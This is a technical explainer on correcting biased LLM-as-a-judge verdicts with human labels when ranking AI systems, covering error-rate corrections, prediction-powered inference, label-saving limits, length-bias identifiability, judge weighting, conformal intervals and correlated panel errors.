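To learn that system A gives the better response on 60% of prompts, the team needs human votes or verified answers on some of the same matches, because more verdicts from the biased judge won't remove its bias. With a few hundred of these labels, the team can detect the bias and correct it. Once it has them, the judge's thousands of verdicts add less information than one might expect.

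### Correcting a win rate step by step

The labelled matches should come from the tournament itself, because a judge's error rates depend on the prompts and on the systems. For one pair of systems, A and B, the team works as follows:

1. Draw matches between A and B at random from those the judge has decided.
2. Have people choose the better response in each match without seeing the judge's verdict.
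3. Take the matches where people chose A and calculate how often the judge agreed. Call this accuracy a_A. Do the same for the matches where people chose B to get a_B.
4. Use the two accuracies to correct the judge's win rate for A.
5. Calculate an interval that allows for uncertainty in the accuracies as well as in the win rate.

The correction in step 4 works backwards from the verdicts. If A is better on a share q of prompts, the judge correctly picks A in q × a_A of all matches and wrongly picks it in (1 − q)(1 − a_B). The observed win rate w is the sum of the two, so

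q = (w − (1 − a_B)) / (a_A + a_B − 1).

The biased judge has w = 0.45, a_A = 0.65 and a_B = 0.85, which gives (0.45 − 0.15) / (0.65 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.60, A's true win rate. But if the team wrongly estimates a_A as 0.75, the result is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50, and A no longer appears to lead. That mistake is easy to make with 100 labelled matches, because only about 60 of them are wins for A, which leaves a margin of error on a_A of 12 points either way.

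The interval therefore has to include this uncertainty. With N verdicts, and with n_A and n_B labelled matches in the two groups, the standard error of q is approximately

√[w(1 − w)/N + q² a_A(1 − a_A)/n_A + (1 − q)² a_B(1 − a_B)/n_B] / (a_A + a_B − 1).

With 10,000 verdicts and 400 labels, the corrected 95% interval runs from 0.51 to 0.69. The uncorrected interval, 0.44 to 0.46, is far narrower but is centered on a biased estimate.

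The denominator, a_A + a_B − 1, is Youden's J, a standard measure of test quality. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to which response is better. For the biased judge it is 0.5, which is also the factor by which the judge's noise shrank A's lead. A small J makes the correction unstable because the formula divides every error by J.

### Combining votes and verdicts

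People chose A in about 60% of the 400 labeled matches, which is a direct estimate of how often people prefer A. The correction formula does not use this estimate. The votes alone give an interval of 0.55 to 0.65, which is narrower than the corrected one.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the votes and uses the judge only to adjust for an unlucky sample:

estimate = people's win rate for A + λ × (judge's win rate in the other matches − judge's win rate in the labelled matches).

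Suppose people chose A in 62% of the labelled matches, while the judge chose A in 47% of those matches and 45% of the unlabelled ones. The labelled sample probably contains slightly too many prompts that suit A. The best weight λ for this judge is about 0.47, so the estimate falls to 0.62 + 0.47 × (0.45 − 0.47) ≈ 0.61. The judge's bias cancels out because it affects both of the judge's win rates for A equally.

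The table gives the 95% margin of error for each method, in percentage points, with 10,000 verdicts from the biased judge.

| Labelled matches | Error-rate correction | Votes alone | Votes and verdicts combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.1 | 9.6 | 8.4 |
| 400 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

When the labels are a random sample of the pair's own matches, the combined method is the better choice. The error-rate correction is still useful for showing how the judge fails. It also works when the team has deliberately labelled more wins for one side than the other, which would distort the vote share.

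These methods correct averages but can't identify which verdicts were wrong, so they can fix a ranking of systems but not a best-of-N choice on a single prompt. For best-of-N selection, the human labels help the team decide which judge to use.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much any such method can gain. They considered a system that gets a score of 0 or 1 on each prompt, such as a loss or a win, and methods whose estimates are unbiased. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones, then even with unlimited verdicts, n labels are worth at most

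n / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. They also proved that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time but no more often than the system scores 1. In that case the judge at most doubles the value of each label. In plainer terms, a judge that is no more accurate than the system it evaluates can save at most half of the labels.

That condition suits a test of right and wrong answers, where a new model may well outperform its judge. It rarely applies to close matches in a tournament. The biased judge agrees with people on 73% of matches, while A wins only 60%, so the limit of two doesn't apply. The general formula does, and it is less generous: ρ² is 0.24, so 100 labels are worth at most 132. For two evenly matched systems and a judge that is equally accurate on both, the formula gives these values:

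| Verdict accuracy | Most that 100 labels can be worth |
|---|---|
| 70% | 119 |
| 80% | 156 |
| 85% | 196 |
| 90% | 278 |
| 95% | 526 |

A judge must therefore be right more than 85% of the time to halve the labelling work on a close pair. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) compared eight generative judges with votes from Chatbot Arena. When neither the judge nor the voter declared a tie, they agreed 72 to 78% of the time. At that level of agreement, 100 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts give about as much precision as 124 to 143 labels alone.

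High agreement alone doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose A wins 90% of its matches according to people, and a judge picks A at random 90% of the time without reading the responses. The judge agrees with people on 82% of matches and has no overall bias, but its verdicts contain no information about which matches A won.

Dorner and colleagues' experiments fit the theory. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the possible saving in human labels stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. It also stayed below two when GPT-4 judged pairs of responses in MT-Bench. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the saving, but not beyond a factor of two for the strongest systems.

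The saving in human labels can be larger when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the maximum saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. A reward model trained on many votes from the same users might be that accurate, and the formula applies to both reward models and generative judges.

### Accepting a little bias for less noise

The limit applies only to unbiased estimates, so a method that tolerates some bias can do better. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the true rate and the judge's error rates together. They wrote the method for a single system's failure rate, but it carries over to a pair of systems. Let n_AB be the number of labelled matches in which people chose A and the judge chose B, and so on, and let m_A and m_B be the judge's verdicts in the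 unlabelled matches. The method looks for the values of q, a_A and a_B that maximise

n_AA log(q a_A) + n_AB log(q(1 − a_A)) + n_BA log((1 − q)(1 − a_B)) + n_BB log((1 − q)a_B) + m_A log(w) + m_B log(1 − w),

where w = q a_A + (1 − q)(1 − a_B), as before.

This search can produce implausible error rates when the labelled sample is small, so Shen and colleagues keep each rate within a 75% interval calculated from the labelled data. With the 400 labels above, a_A would have to lie between about 0.61 and 0.68, and a_B between about 0.81 and 0.88. These intervals narrow as the number of labels grows.

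A 75% interval misses the true rate about a quarter of the time, which biases the result, but the estimates vary less. Shen and colleagues report up to about 9% lower mean squared error than comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower with a version that estimates separate error rates for verdicts of different confidence. An unbiased method would need roughly 10% and 43% more labels, respectively, to match those reductions. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

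### The danger of sharing error rates

Ten systems make 45 pairs, so 100 labels per pair would take 4,500 votes. Measuring the judge's error rates on one pair and applying them to the rest would take fewer votes, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can fail badly.

Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, then marked each answer's reasoning as right or wrong. Fiedler compared several estimates of Gemma 3's accuracy lead over Qwen, in percentage points, with the lead calculated from the answer key.

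| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with each system's own error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI, with labels for both systems | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's, which is close to useless. When both systems share one set of error rates, the correction amounts to dividing the raw gap by J. Dividing by 0.38 turned a raw gap of −12.7, which already had the wrong sign, into about −33. The 95% interval ran from −49 to −19, so the wrong result looked conclusive.

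Separate error rates avoided the false certainty, but the interval became too wide to be useful, from −64 to +53 for Mistral Large. PPI put the right system ahead with the same total number of labels as the shared correction, but it exaggerated the lead. When judges are this poor, Fiedler advises doubting every estimate rather than picking the most convenient one.

Fiedler proposes that a team check whether J is large enough and whether it differs between the systems before trusting a correction. Passing both checks doesn't prove that the systems can safely share a correction. On the mathematics questions, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance. The systems' true accuracies were 0.3 points apart, yet the shared correction put Qwen ahead by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and neither interval included zero.

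In a pairwise tournament, applying one pair's error rates to another can even reverse a result that the raw verdicts had right. Suppose a third system, C, is better than B on 45% of prompts, and the judge is 75% accurate whichever of them is better. The judge picks C in 47.5% of matches, which correctly puts B ahead. Correcting this figure with the rates from A against B gives (0.475 − 0.15) / 0.5 = 0.65, a large lead for C. J is 0.5 for both pairs, so the team has to compare both accuracies, not just J, to detect the problem.

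### Corrections that use no labels

If labels are expensive, a statistical model that finds the bias in the verdicts themselves sounds ideal. One approach is to add a length term to the Bradley–Terry model, as Katoch and colleagues did. The judge's preference then depends on

θ_A − θ_B + c(x_A − x_B),

where θ is quality, x is length and c is the judge's taste for length. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that comparisons between fixed responses cannot separate θ from c. Suppose a judge's verdicts put a long response one unit ahead of a short one. The long response may be one unit better and the judge unbiased, or the two may be equally good and the judge biased by one unit. Both explanations predict exactly the same verdicts, however many the team collects. In 48 sets of real verdicts, changing c made no difference to how well the model fitted.

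Software will still print a value for c because it makes an extra assumption, usually that quality and length are unrelated. The correction can help when this assumption holds. On test answers whose length was unrelated to their quality, it raised the share of the five best answers that Llama-3.1-8B identified from 50% to 82%. When longer answers really are better, the correction removes some of their deserved lead. Position bias is different because swapping the order of the responses reveals it.

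In a ranking of whole systems, the length of each system's answers varies from prompt to prompt, so a statistical model can estimate the effect of length on the judge's decisions. But that estimate combines the judge's length bias with any real improvement that comes with a longer answer.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues offer two remedies. The team can label at least ten items and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with those labels. In 6,000 trial decisions, this check never wrongly allowed a correction, though the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. Alternatively, it can show the judge the same content in a short and a long version. If the extra words add nothing, any preference for the long version is a matter of the judge's taste.

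Another approach gives better judges more weight. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extend the Bradley–Terry model with a number γ for each judge:

P(judge k prefers A to B) = σ(γ_k(s_A − s_B)).

Here s is a system's strength. A judge with γ near 0 chooses almost at random, while a judge with a large γ responds strongly to small differences in strength. The software estimates the strengths and the γ values together, so judges whose verdicts fit the common ranking count for more.

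With 10 judges and 20 systems from Chatbot Arena, weighting raised the Spearman correlation with the human ranking from 0.970 to 0.996. It also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, although GPT-4's lead over the next system was far smaller than the margin of error.

The method assumes that the judges err independently once their γ values and the systems' strengths are known. If three of four judges prefer long answers, the common ranking will favour length, and the judge that ignores length will look unreliable and lose weight. Xu, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that γ measures how decisive a judge is rather than how often it is right. A judge that exaggerates every gap can therefore get a high γ. Weighting is a good way to reduce noise from weak judges, but it does not protect against a bias that most of the panel shares.

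### Ratings for a system that nobody has voted on

Developers often have many human votes on older systems but none on a new one. Kargi and Salinas use the older votes to put the judge's ratings on the human scale. They tested eight generative judges on 55 systems from Chatbot Arena, leaving out each system's human votes in turn.

With ordinary win–loss verdicts, the judges mostly ranked the systems well but overrated strong systems and underrated weak ones, with an average error of 45.9 Elo points. Each judge had graded responses on six criteria, so Kargi and Salinas replaced each verdict with a soft vote, σ(βs), where s is the difference between the two responses' average grades. They chose β so that the soft votes matched human votes on the other systems. For the judge Qwen3.5-27B, β was 0.60, so a lead of one grade point counted as a 65% chance of winning and a lead of three points as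 86%. The average error over the eight judges fell to 17.9 Elo points, while the order of the systems barely changed.

They then used conformal prediction, which turns the errors on older systems into an interval for a new one:

1. Rate each older system with the judge and record how far the rating is from the human one.
2. Divide that distance by the standard error of the judge's rating.
3. Sort the results and, for a 90% interval, take a value near the top. With 27 older systems, it is the 26th smallest.
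4. Multiply this value by the new system's standard error, and add and subtract the product from its rating.

These intervals were typically 132 to 261 Elo points wide with win–loss verdicts, depending on the judge, and 74 to 143 points wide with the calibrated soft votes. Even the narrowest extend 37 points either way, and a system with a 37-point lead wins about 55% of its matches. The intervals can place a new system in the right part of a ranking but won't separate it from its neighbours.

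The 90% guarantee assumes that the new system is exchangeable with the older ones, meaning that the judge's error on it is like another draw from the same pool. Training a system to score well with the judge breaks that assumption, and a new model family or a different mix of prompts might too. The guarantee is also an average over systems, so the intervals can fail more than 10% of the time for one kind of system, such as the strongest.

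### Why a panel helps less than expected

A majority vote gains little when the panel's members make the same mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (July 2026) sampled the same judge several times on LLMBar, a test with deliberately misleading responses, and measured how correlated the errors were. The correlation, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when every vote makes the same mistake, was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges.

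Yang and colleagues use a formula to predict a panel's accuracy from the correlation between its judges' errors. With a correlation of 0.68, the majority vote of five judges who are each 70% accurate would be right only 71% of the time, compared with 84% if their errors were independent. On LLMBar, the formula's predictions were typically within 0.8 percentage points of the observed accuracy, while predictions that assumed independence were off by 7.8 points.

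For Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge was right less than half the time. Five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%. The example does show that the votes differed little.

These panels were repeated samples from one model, which is the least varied kind of panel. Panels that mixed model families also fell short of what we would expect if their errors were independent, so adding another developer's model isn't enough to make them independent.

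### Can the two kinds of judge check each other?

Whether a reward model and a generative judge make different mistakes depends on which models are used. In *CHARM*, Skywork's generative judge and reward model were both biased towards the SimPO version of Gemma, so comparing their results would have missed the bias, while a comparison with DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-8B would have revealed it.

The team can measure the overlap on its labelled matches. If e₁ and e₂ are the two judges' error rates and e₁₂ is the share of matches that both get wrong, the correlation between their errors is

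(e₁₂ − e₁e₂) / √[e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)].

In the earlier example of a paired significance test, the reward model was wrong on 250 of 1,000 pairs, the generative judge on 280, and both on 160. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 70. The correlation between their errors is 0.46. When the two judges agree, they are right 80% of the time, compared with 75% for the reward model alone. With independent errors, they would be right 89% of the time when they agreed.

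Labelling only the disagreements would therefore reveal 90 of the reward model's 250 errors and miss the 160 that the generative judge shares. The team can still label disagreements at a higher rate than agreements, as long as it also labels a random sample of agreements and weights the two groups by their actual frequency.

Wrong human votes make judges look more alike than they are, because each one counts against every judge that was right. If 10% of votes are wrong, two independent judges with 80% accuracy will appear to have an error correlation of 0.17. Using verified answers or collecting several votes per match reduces this problem.

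When the goal is to rank systems, the direction of the judges' errors matters more than how often both judges err together. For each pair of systems, the team can subtract the win rate in human votes from each judge's win rate and compare the results. If both judges overrate the same systems, their agreement on the order is weak evidence that the order is right. The team can often use disagreements between judges that overrate different systems to find where the ranking needs human votes.

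### Choosing between the reward model, the generative judge and people

For a ranking of systems, these steps lead to a choice:

1. If software can check the answers, rank the systems by the results of that check and skip the judges.
2. Otherwise, have people label 100 to 400 random matches for each pair of systems that matters to the decision. If their votes settle the order, stop there.
3. Calculate both accuracies for each judge on those labels. Don't use a judge on any pair where the interval for J includes zero.
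4. Combine the votes with the verdicts of the judge that correlates better with them. If the two are about equal, use the reward model because it costs less to run.
5. Use both judges if their errors overlap little, and send extra disagreements to people.
6. If the corrected interval still includes a tie, collect more human votes on that pair or report it as unresolved.

For best-of-N selection, the team uses labelled prompts to compare the quality of the responses each judge picks. If the difference is negligible, the team uses the cheaper judge. Without labels, the team can report only the judge's preference.

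Fiedler and Yang and colleagues both provide checklists for reporting such results. Besides the figures that belong with the stopping rule, a report on a tournament should state:

- whether the ranking uses raw or corrected verdicts, and the method of correction
- how many matches people labelled for each pair, how the team chose them and how many people voted on each
- the judge's accuracy for each side of each pair, and J, with intervals
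- any pair whose correction used error rates from another pair
- which sources of chance the intervals cover, such as the choice of prompts, the labelled sample and repeated runs of the judge
- for a panel, the correlation between the judges' errors as well as the number of judges
- how many verdicts the software could not read and how it counted them, since Yang and colleagues' own debate experiment counted unreadable first-round verdicts as votes for response A
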